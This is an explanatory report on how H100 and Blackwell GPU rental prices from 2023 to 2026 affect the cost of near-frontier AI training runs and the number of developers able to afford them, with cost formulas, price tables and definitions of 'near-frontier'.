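# How Falling Compute Prices Change the Number of Developers Able to Train Near-Frontier AI Models

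## What near-frontier training is and who counts as able to do it

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the process of finding good values for them by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over text, code and images. The arithmetic runs on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers buy or rent by the hour, so the hourly price affects who can train such a model. Rental prices for the H100, Nvidia's main AI training chip of 2023 and 2024, fell in 2024 and 2025 and rebounded in 2026. It is hard to say how many developers these price changes added or excluded, partly because "able to train a near-frontier model" can mean several different things.

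The number of developers able to train near-frontier models affects competition and oversight. If only a handful of companies can train them, customers have few suppliers to choose from, and governments have few companies to inspect. The think tank CNAS believes rising costs may leave an oligopoly at the frontier even as earlier frontier capabilities spread quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that as more actors become able to train models with dangerous capabilities, coordination gets harder, and accidents and misuse become more likely.

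### How a developer makes a large model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer splits a huge body of text into short pieces called tokens and has the model predict each next token. After every batch, software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, or loss. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, so the developer then tunes it, usually with worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the parameters are adjusted to favor those that scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and be helpful.

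Pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, according to the research institute Epoch AI, but the later stages can now use a significant amount too. They can also improve a model considerably. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The "final training run" therefore has to include these later stages, but it excludes the experiments that preceded it.

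Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For pretraining they usually approximate the total as

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and T is the number of tokens. Roughly two of the six operations go into making the guess and four into correcting the parameters. Reinforcement learning costs more per token, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them: *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts it at 8 × N for each generated token, or 10 × N if a second copy of the model serves as a reference.

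Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. Converting GPU-hours to operations requires the chip's peak speed and its utilization, the share of that speed a run achieves in practice. Utilization falls below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data, for each other and for repairs.

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports pretraining a small model in about 235,000 GPU-hours over 23 days, on up to 512 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An A100 peaks at about 312 trillion operations per second, and average utilization was 21%. Multiplying GPU-hours, peak speed and utilization gives 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is consistent with the reported 5.7 × 10^22 for all training stages. Those stages took about 250,000 GPU-hours in total, or €500,000 at an assumed €2 per hour. Utilization affects this cost as much as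 the rental price does. The best stretches of the run reached 31%, and at that rate throughout, pretraining would have needed about a third fewer hours.

EngGPT2 is far from the frontier. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, a common regulatory threshold, uses about 175 times as much compute as EngGPT2's did. A single H100 at 40% utilization would take about 800 years to complete a run that size, so developers run thousands of linked chips together for weeks or months.

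Developers can buy their chips or rent them, and the difference is large for a newcomer. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the hardware behind GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, cost $800 million to buy. The value that this hardware lost during the final run, plus the electricity, came to only $40 million. A company that will keep using its chips can treat the $40 million as the cost of the run, but it must first raise the $800 million. Renting leaves that purchase to the chips' owner, often a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips), which charges a margin. When Cottier and colleagues priced runs at public rental rates, the costs were about twice as high on average as when they counted only lost hardware value and electricity.

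### Three meanings of "near-frontier"

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. "Near-frontier" has at least three reasonable definitions.

Near-frontier developers can be defined as those able to match a fixed capability, such as GPT-4's, or those able to train with a fixed amount of compute, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They can also be defined by a fixed lag, for example as those whose models match what the best public models could do a year earlier.

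The choice makes a real difference to the count. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and also lists estimated training compute for some models. Below are six of those models, as of the end of May 2026. The capability line is about 126, the score of the original GPT-4. The lag line is 147.3, the score of OpenAI's o3, the best public model a year earlier.

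| Model | Release | Training FLOP | ECI | Matches GPT-4 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Within a year of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | yes | yes | yes |
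| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | yes | no | no |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | yes | no | yes |

All six pass on capability, four on compute and three on lag. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scores 20 points higher, so a rule based on compute counts the weaker model and skips the stronger one. I'd be wrong to hide how soft some of these entries are:

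Epoch AI marks its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2 misses the lag line by less than a point, which is small compared with the width of its confidence interval (143 to 152).

Compute is still a practical measure because a developer knows its own figure before the model exists, while capability can only be tested afterwards. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend it as a first filter for picking out models that need closer scrutiny, and they want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. Outsiders have a harder time estimating compute because the leading labs mostly keep it secret. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Where it had to infer compute from benchmark scores, it used a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

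A compute threshold can also miss the models it was meant to cover. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Using a lag to define near-frontier also has a weakness, because the lag depends on the test. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four months on the overall index in May 2026. On cyber skills the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A one-year window is wide enough to cover both gaps, but a six-month window is not.

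### Fixed and moving targets

GPT-4's capability and 10^25 FLOP are fixed targets: they stay put while the field moves on. The lag is a moving target. For 2023, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted 4 models above 10^25 FLOP but 11 within a factor of ten of the largest run. In their forecast to 2028 the fixed line catches more new models every year, while the relative line catches about the same number. So "the number is exploding" and "the number has barely changed" can both be true of the same years. (A third convention is no help at all for counting. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as those in the top ten by compute at release, which settles the size of the club in advance.)

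Pilz and colleagues explain why cheaper compute affects fixed and moving performance targets differently. Chip prices determine how many operations a given budget can buy, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. When either improves, a given performance costs less (the access effect), and a given budget reaches a higher performance (the performance effect). If the target is fixed, only the access effect matters, so cheaper chips can only increase the number of developers able to reach it. If the target moves with the frontier, the performance effect counteracts the access effect, because the leading developers get cheaper chips too and can use them to raise the target.

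Suppose the leader spends $100 million on compute for each year's model, methods stay the same, and chip prices halve in January and stay there. That year, a follower can match the leader's previous model for $50 million. The next year, matching the leader's previous model costs $100 million again, because the leader trained it at the new price with twice the compute. A lasting fall in prices therefore makes it cheaper to match the leader only for about as long as the follower's lag, which is one year here. This assumes that the leader puts the whole saving into a bigger run and pays the same price as everyone else. If it does not, the follower's saving lasts longer.

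A moving threshold seems better than a fixed one for studying competition, because customers compare a model with what else they can buy today, and few would pay much for another GPT-4. A near-frontier model is therefore one that matches what the best public models could do no more than about a year earlier. Fixed thresholds are still useful for oversight, because a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out.

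### Training, adapting and merely having the money

Many organizations release capable models by downloading open weights that someone else pretrained and continuing the training, for example to improve a language the original handles badly. Producing the released model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) took a total of about 53,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, excluding tests and discarded runs. *Thomson* (2026), a similar project, reports 87,842 GPU-hours on the newer B200 for its larger model. Near-frontier training from scratch takes millions of GPU-hours. Adapting an existing model costs much less because another organization has already paid for the pretraining.

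A developer that adapts downloaded weights may well offer a near-frontier model, but it does not count here as able to train one, because its next model depends on another company's decision to publish weights again. It can keep the weights it already has, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, downloaded weights cannot be recalled. Distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model, is a less clear case. A developer that pretrains its own parameters and also distills does count as training from scratch, though its cost is low partly because someone else paid for the stronger model.

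Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Organizations that have never trained a near-frontier model therefore hold many chips, and some of them could presumably train one if they wanted to. Others could not, because training at this scale is a hard engineering problem and, as Pilz and colleagues note, compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model. Counting released models misses developers who could train one but have not, while counting everyone with enough chips or money includes many who would fail. A release is stronger evidence of ability, but it only shows that a developer could train a near-frontier model at the time, and the developer may not keep up as the frontier advances.

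### The condition

In words, a developer is able to train a near-frontier model if its budget covers the development cost and it can also obtain the chips, the power and the people. As inequalities:

B ≥ D, and G ≥ G\*, W ≥ W\*, S ≥ S\*

B is what the developer can spend on one model. D is the development cost, which covers the final training run, experiments, failed runs, data and staff. G is the number of chips the developer can get at the same time, W is the electric power available to run them, and S is the skilled staff it can hire. The starred letters are the amounts the model requires. All four inequalities must hold at the same time.

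The price of a GPU-hour appears only in the compute part of D. A lower price therefore lets a developer qualify only if money was what it lacked and the saving is big enough to close the gap. For example, a price fall can bring in an experienced team that has a cluster available but only two-thirds of the budget. A sovereign wealth fund with a billion dollars but nobody who has ever run a large training job would still fail on S, however low the price fell.

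## GPU rental prices from 2023 to 2026

The price of an H100-hour depends on how the customer buys it. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Contract customers commit for months or years, often pay part of the money up front, and usually get a lower rate. Advertised rates can also differ from transaction prices, which are what customers actually pay. Much of the confusion over whether GPU prices are rising or falling comes from comparing different kinds of prices.

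Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s*, published in October 2024, reports a steeper fall in prices than other sources do. Cheah co-founded Featherless.AI, which sells inference (running trained models for customers). By his account, H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour, then for more than $8 in 2023, while startups rushed to train models before their next funding round. At the start of 2024, several providers charged about $2.85. By August, bidders at auctions could rent small numbers of H100s for a few days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour, and in October seven resale markets had offers under $2.

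The drop "from $8 to $2" compares what a customer who urgently needed GPUs paid in 2023 with what someone paid for leftover capacity a year later. Contract prices fell much less. One-year contracts cost around $3.05 per H100-hour in the first half of 2023, according to the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. They reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, according to the firm's *The Great GPU Shortage*, a fall of about 44% over more than two years. The table gives selected periods from the price history, in dollars per H100-hour. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices the firm collected, and the contract prices assume that the customer prepays a quarter.

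| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
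| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out | – |

The contract price kept falling for a year after Cheah's article, then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, returning to its level of spring 2024.

The two accounts of 2023 are not fully consistent. Cheah recalls providers pushing three-to-five-year commitments at $4 or more, while SemiAnalysis puts typical one-year deals at around $3, and a longer commitment should normally be cheaper. My guess is that SemiAnalysis's figure is closer to the typical price and Cheah's is closer to what a startup in a hurry had to accept.

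Prices after April 2026 come from other series, which do not continue the one-year contract series. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that a transaction index for H100s at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour on October 16, up 4.6% in 30 days. The latest reading is $2.95 on November 28, up 2.1% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Treating $1.70 and $2.95 as points in one series would exaggerate the rise, because on-demand H100s already cost $2.20 to $3.00 at the end of 2025.

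### What the indexes measure

SemiAnalysis builds its contract index from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. It checks the answers against transactions, including a few it arranged itself. Most rental volume goes through contracts of six months or longer at privately negotiated prices, so a survey is one of the few ways to learn what renters pay. However, outsiders can't check the answers, and SemiAnalysis sells data to the industry it surveys.

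The firm's composite index averages prices that software collects every hour from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces, with the most weight on the large clouds. The software rejects implausible jumps, carries the last price forward when a source stops reporting, and blends in new survey results gradually. These rules keep errors out, but they probably also make the index slow to reflect price changes. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80 while one-year contract prices rose 38%, so a reader who followed only the composite would have missed the rebound.

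On-demand prices can also mislead because a provider may post a price when it has no chips available. Providers usually keep their hourly rate fixed for a long time and change it only when too many chips sit idle or none do, so a shortage shows up as a lack of stock before it raises the price. From February 2026, the on-demand column in SemiAnalysis's price history reads "sold out".

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks these posted rates and takes the median across providers. In early November, the H100 median was $3.92 on-demand and $3.26 reserved. Rates varied widely between providers, with H200 listings ranging from $2.09 at one small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. Only 30% of H100 listings had confirmed availability.

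In mid-October the median advertised H100 price was $3.53, 79 cents above the transaction index for the same week. This gap isn't a reliable measure of the discount a good negotiator gets because, as EconoTimes points out, the two samples are too different for a direct comparison. The transaction index covers only neoclouds and gives larger rentals more weight, whereas the advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers.

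A developer planning a training run of several months would normally sign a contract, so the one-year contract price is the best guide to what training costs, although it has the fewest public data points.

### Why prices fell in 2024 and 2025

Cheah first points to late deliveries. Many customers who ordered H100s in 2023 waited six months or more, so many of the chips ordered at the height of the shortage went into service only after the rush had passed. An H100 rented at $4.70 an hour could pay for itself in under a year and a half, which had drawn many new providers into the business.

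Customers then began to compete with the providers. During the shortage, many model startups had signed contracts for three to five years, often paying at least half in advance. Once a startup had trained its model, it had years of GPU time left and little to run on it. It could undercut every regular provider because it had already committed the money, and any rent was better than leaving the GPUs idle. Startups resold this capacity through platforms such as SF Compute and Vast.ai, sometimes by auction.

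Demand from companies training their own models was shrinking too. Meta's Llama 3 and other open-weight models had become good enough for most business uses, so many companies fine-tuned one of these instead of training their own as planned. Fine-tuning usually takes a single server of eight GPUs, by Cheah's estimate, while training even a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch takes 16 servers or more.

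Investors noticed this too and sharply cut funding for new foundation-model companies, which train general-purpose models from scratch. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world might want 16 or more H100 servers for such training, while more than 50 clusters of at least that size existed. Meanwhile, the largest developers, such as Meta and xAI, were moving to their own clusters.

The team count is a rough personal estimate, and Cheah's company earns money when people use open models. But SemiAnalysis, which has a different business, also says that before late 2025 providers had plenty of GPUs to rent and competed hard on price.

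This complicates the idea that cheaper GPUs bring in more developers, because in 2024 the causation ran partly the other way. H100s became cheap partly because companies had given up training models from scratch. Those companies could have come back at $2 an hour, but they would have had to beat Llama 3, which was free. Cheah also saw almost no new ones being founded. A price fall of the same size might have a very different effect if it were caused by a flood of new chips while as many companies wanted to train as before.

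### Why prices rose in 2026

According to SemiAnalysis, demand for H100s held firm because more people were using AI models, particularly open-weight ones. In the autumn of 2025, most observers had expected H100 rental prices to keep falling because Nvidia was shipping Blackwell, its next generation of GPUs, which does the same work at a lower cost.

Agents then increased demand for GPUs. These AI systems carry out long tasks in many steps, often in teams, and use more GPU time than a chatbot answering one question because they produce far more text. Image and video generators also increased demand. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter, and customers took most of the remaining spare GPU capacity during January and February.

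A memory shortage kept new supply from relieving the GPU shortage. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, partly to protect their margins. Some GPU providers then delayed or dropped planned clusters because they no longer expected high enough returns. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

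Older chips didn't come back on the market either. When H100 contracts from 2023 and 2024 ran out, customers renewed them, some at the original rate and some for four more years. AI labs waiting for new Blackwell clusters also kept their older ones. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

Open-weight models pushed GPU rental prices down in 2024 by giving companies a reason not to train their own models, but by 2026 they were pushing prices up because they gave companies a reason to rent GPUs for inference. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a study by Ornn, which publishes GPU price indexes, found in September that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Ornn argues that the demand for inference keeps older GPUs useful for longer than their owners assume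 in their accounts.

SemiAnalysis, which helps AI labs find GPUs and sells research on the companies that own them, predicted in the spring that rents were more likely to rise than fall, and they did rise. On October 1 the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17% to 21%. The H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50, the H200 from $4.50 to $5.40, and the B200, the basic Blackwell chip, from $7.15 to $8.50. The B300, a stronger Blackwell, went from $7.85 to $9.50, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

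### H100 and B200 per useful operation

A B200 costs two to three times as much to rent per hour as an H100, but it also completes more operations in that hour. For training, the relevant price is the hourly rate divided by the number of operations completed per hour, which depends on the chip's peak speed and utilization.

In the 16-bit number format common in training, an H100 peaks at about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second and a B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15. At equal utilization, the B200 therefore costs less per operation if it rents for less than about 2.3 times the H100's price. The table assumes 40% utilization for both.

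| Price type | H100 per hour | B200 per hour | Ratio | H100 per 10^18 operations | B200 per 10^18 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied price, November 28 (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $9.52 | 3.2 | $2.07 | $2.94 |
| Advertised on-demand median, November (Sarı) | $3.92 | $7.99 | 2.0 | $2.75 | $2.47 |
| Nebius on-demand, from October 1 (钛媒体) | $4.50 | $8.50 | 1.9 | $3.16 | $2.62 |

At list prices, operations cost 10% to 17% less on the B200 than on the H100. At the implied prices, they cost about 30% less on the H100, which fits SemiAnalysis's remark that H100s can offer the best value for training.

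The reversal happens because the H100's implied price is below its advertised median, while the B200's is above its own. This could reflect the different samples. It could also mean that posted B200 prices are lower than current market prices, since only 15% of B200 listings had confirmed availability.

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and on November 28 it rented for $6.88, more than twice the H100's price. The extra memory isn't worth paying for if a developer only needs arithmetic, but it matters a great deal for serving large models, so the premium is more evidence that inference has been driving prices.

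These estimates are approximate. A B200 at 30% utilization costs a third more per operation than one at 40%, and developers often need time to get a new chip running well. The B200 can also train in a 4-bit format that the H100 lacks, and the same training run needs fewer B200s than H100s. A developer who moves from an H100 to a B200 pays about three times as much per chip-hour, but at most about 40% more per operation.

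### SpaceX's price cuts and the market in December 2026

In late November, several outlets reported, based on a SemiAnalysis client note, that SpaceX had cut the prices at which it rents GPUs to Anthropic, Google and smaller customers. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) carried a detailed account of the note by the Chinese news service Cailianshe. SpaceX had reportedly lowered the rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Anthropic was also reportedly giving up about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, about 23% below the market rate.

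The note is not public, and on November 27 neither company had confirmed any of this, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied on X the next day. He wrote that deployments of up to roughly 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper, but that some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive and the average price was rising. Because SpaceX rents out GPUs, Musk has an interest in saying that the average price is rising. He would not gain from inventing a price drop for smaller deployments, and that part of his reply supports the report of cheaper small clusters.

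Prices for small clusters probably did fall, but from a very high level. Ornn's transaction index had the B200 at $9.07 and the B300 at $10.87 that week, so even the new rate of $10–12 was not low. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and the cut brought their price down to about what Anthropic and Google were paying.

The discount could reach clusters big enough for a near-frontier run, because "small" is relative. At 40% utilization, 5,000 B200s running for 90 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, more than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 and about six times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. It is less clear whether the discount would apply to such a run, because training needs tightly connected chips and Musk described some of those clusters as getting more expensive.

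There were other signs of weakness. Ornn's indexes had dropped from their autumn peaks by 9% for the B200, 16% for the H200 and 24% for the B300. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a report that SemiAnalysis told clients it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown". New American rules had just barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which frees those chips for others. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". As at the start of the 2024 slide, some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

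Demand for GPUs may also weaken. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that GPU rents rose this year while the prices customers pay for AI output fell. People use more AI as it gets cheaper, but spending has slowed sharply. If AI companies earn less from each GPU-hour, they will presumably stop bidding up rents at some point.

Even so, rental prices are not generally falling in early December 2026. In the week to November 28, the H100, H200 and B200 all rose, and only the B300 fell. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Ornn recorded a single dip in on-demand prices after the new rules, and that the index company Silicon Data found no sign of weaker demand. Over three months, the B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's. Ornn's latest B200 price is 35% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

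Prices may well fall in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and a senior Goldman Sachs trader named oversupply as the biggest medium-term risk. Dell's chief operating officer, however, expects demand to exceed supply by even more than in 2026. SpaceX's H200 offer suggests that this large GPU owner leans toward expecting a fall, since it asked $5 for early 2027 when the market price was $6.53.

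## How the cost of a training run is calculated

Given an hourly price, the compute cost of a final training run takes one line of arithmetic:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The cost of a training run is the number of GPU-hours it takes multiplied by the price per GPU-hour. An H100 GPU has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. At 40% utilization it completes about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or 8,000 H100s running for a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much.

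| Price per H100-hour | Kind of price | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | Urgent rentals, 2023 | $56 million | $560 million |
| $3.05 | One-year contract, first half of 2023 | $21 million | $214 million |
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 | $12 million | $119 million |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | $17 million | $165 million |
| $2.95 | Implied price, November 28, 2026 | $21 million | $207 million |

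The $8 row is included mainly as a warning, because anyone renting 8,000 chips for a year would probably have signed a contract at closer to $3. At contract prices, the cost of a 10^26 run fell by $95 million between early 2023 and October 2025, but about half of that saving was gone by March.

### Plausible ranges for the inputs

The FLOP count varies far more than the other inputs. Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 both pass the one-year test for a near-frontier model, but Grok 4 took an estimated 86 times as much compute. Rental prices have never changed by close to that much. At $2.35 an hour and 40% utilization, Grok 4's run would cost about $825 million and Kimi K2.5's just under $10 million.

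*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) is a useful guide to the other inputs. It uses the same formula to estimate the cost of models from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and 15% to 35% utilization in pretraining. The utilization range is low because it applies to the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and links to other chips. Utilization on other hardware varies widely. EngGPT2 averaged 21% on A100s, while BLOOM, an open model from 2022, reached 48% on the same chip, according to Cottier and colleagues. Assuming 40% therefore means assuming a capable team and a well-connected cluster.

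Denain and Wu treat the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Combining the two ranges gives a central cost of about $260 million for 10^26 FLOP, with an 80% chance that the true cost is between $150 million and $450 million. The central cost is far above the $165 million in the table, mostly because the middle of their utilization range is 23%.

A developer with a signed contract faces less of this uncertainty than an outsider. It knows its price exactly and can measure utilization in a short test run, so it mainly has to estimate how much time it will lose to breakdowns.

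### Number format and utilization

BF16, the usual training format, stores each number in 16 bits, and FP8 uses 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, so a developer has to keep rounding errors from spoiling the run, but the chip can process more of them per second. On chips of the H100's generation, switching from BF16 to FP8 usually doubles the speed. Denain and Wu assume a smaller gain, with an FP8 peak of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about 1.5 times the BF16 speed. The table shows the cost of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at $2.35 an hour under each assumption.

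| Utilization | BF16 | FP8, 1.5 times as fast | FP8, twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $440 million | $288 million | $220 million |
| 25% | $264 million | $173 million | $132 million |
| 40% | $165 million | $108 million | $83 million |
| 50% | $132 million | $86 million | $66 million |

A developer that switches to FP8 will probably have lower utilization, which puts it on a different row of the table. Suppose a BF16 run has 40% utilization, so that arithmetic at peak speed would take 40% of the run and the chips spend the other 60% waiting. If FP8 halves the arithmetic time and the waiting time stays the same, the run takes 80% as long as before. Utilization drops to 25%, because it is now measured against a peak twice as high, and the cost falls from $165 million to $132 million. The saving is usually somewhat larger than this because shorter numbers also take less time to move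 between chips, though it is limited by the calculations that have to stay in 16 bits.

Reinforcement learning lowers utilization much further, because the chips spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory while the model generates its attempts. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that people outside the labs know little about it. If a run of 10^26 FLOP in BF16 does four-fifths of its operations at 40% utilization and the remaining fifth, the reinforcement learning, at 10%, the reinforcement learning takes as many GPU-hours as everything else combined. The run then costs $264 million, compared with $165 million if all of it ran at 40%. FLOP counts therefore become a worse guide to spending as developers shift work into reinforcement learning.

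### Owned chips and rented chips

The formula calculates the cost of a run as if the developer rented every chip. Cottier and colleagues compared that method with one for developers that own their chips. Their paper covers models published up to the end of 2023, so its dollar figures are out of date, but most public estimates are still based on these two methods.

The owner's method starts with the hardware's purchase price. For an A100 at its 2020 price of $15,000, it multiplies by 1.66 to add the chip's share of the server and by 1.23 to add the network between servers, for a total of about $30,600. The method assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips arrive, and counts the value lost during the run as the run's hardware cost. This is about $1.13 per hour for a new A100. If the run starts two years later, the hourly cost is $0.59, because the chip has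 already lost nearly half its value. Electricity adds roughly a tenth to the hourly cost.

The cloud-price method multiplies chip-hours by a rental price from about the time the developer would have obtained the chips. Cottier and colleagues normally used the rate for a three-year commitment, even for shorter rentals, because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were often well below list price.

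The two methods give similar growth rates. The cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 under the owner's method and 2.6 under the cloud method, and the difference is not statistically significant.

Some of the twofold gap between the two methods' dollar figures comes from real costs that the owner's method omits, so the gap overstates the cloud companies' profit margin. Cottier and colleagues did not count the data center building, its maintenance and staff, or the interest on money borrowed to buy the chips. An owner has to pay for these too, so its true cost probably lies between the two estimates.

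The owner's method came out too low in both available checks against actual bills. Meta's OPT-175B cost about $1.98 million at the hourly rate in its training log, while the cloud method gave $1.5 million and the owner's method $0.7 million. BLOOM's final run accounted for about $1.2 million of the project budget, while the cloud method gave $2 million and the owner's method $0.8–0.9 million. Two small models from 2022 are weak evidence, though, and Cottier and colleagues expect their individual estimates to be accurate only within a factor of three or four, or five for models trained on Google's own chips.

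The assumption of steady depreciation also fits recent rental prices poorly. At 28% a year, an H100 would have lost about 60% of its value between early 2023 and March 2026, but one-year rents fell by only 23%. Rent and resale value aren't the same thing, but a chip that still earns about three-quarters of its original rent is unlikely to have lost most of its value. An owner that trained on H100s in early 2026 therefore probably used up less hardware value than the method implies, but it gave up more rent, since it could have leased out the same chips at $2.35 an hour.

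A newcomer usually has no chips and no special deal with a cloud company, so the rental price is the right one for counting the developers who can afford a run. The owner's method better suits companies like Google and Meta.

### Newer estimates

Epoch AI keeps a list of training costs, calculated with the owner's method in 2023 dollars, and still estimates that costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. The last column of the table below divides each cost by the model's compute.

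| Model | Published | Training FLOP | Estimated cost | Cost per 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $19 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $6 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $13 million |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $10 million |
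| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | $10 million |

Google's figure is low partly because it designs its own chips, which Cottier and colleagues think cost it about $5,000 each, far less than Nvidia charges. Among the other models, the cost of an operation roughly halved between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Compute grew 24-fold over the same period, so Grok 4 cost over twelve times as much to train as GPT-4 despite the cheaper operations.

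In 2024, Cottier and colleagues extended the trend and concluded that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At 2.4-fold growth from Grok 4, the cost would pass that mark in the spring of 2026. But the trend follows the ten most compute-intensive models at any time, so it measures what the biggest spenders spend rather than what a developer has to spend to build a frontier model. In December, Anthropic supplied some evidence that a developer can build one for less.

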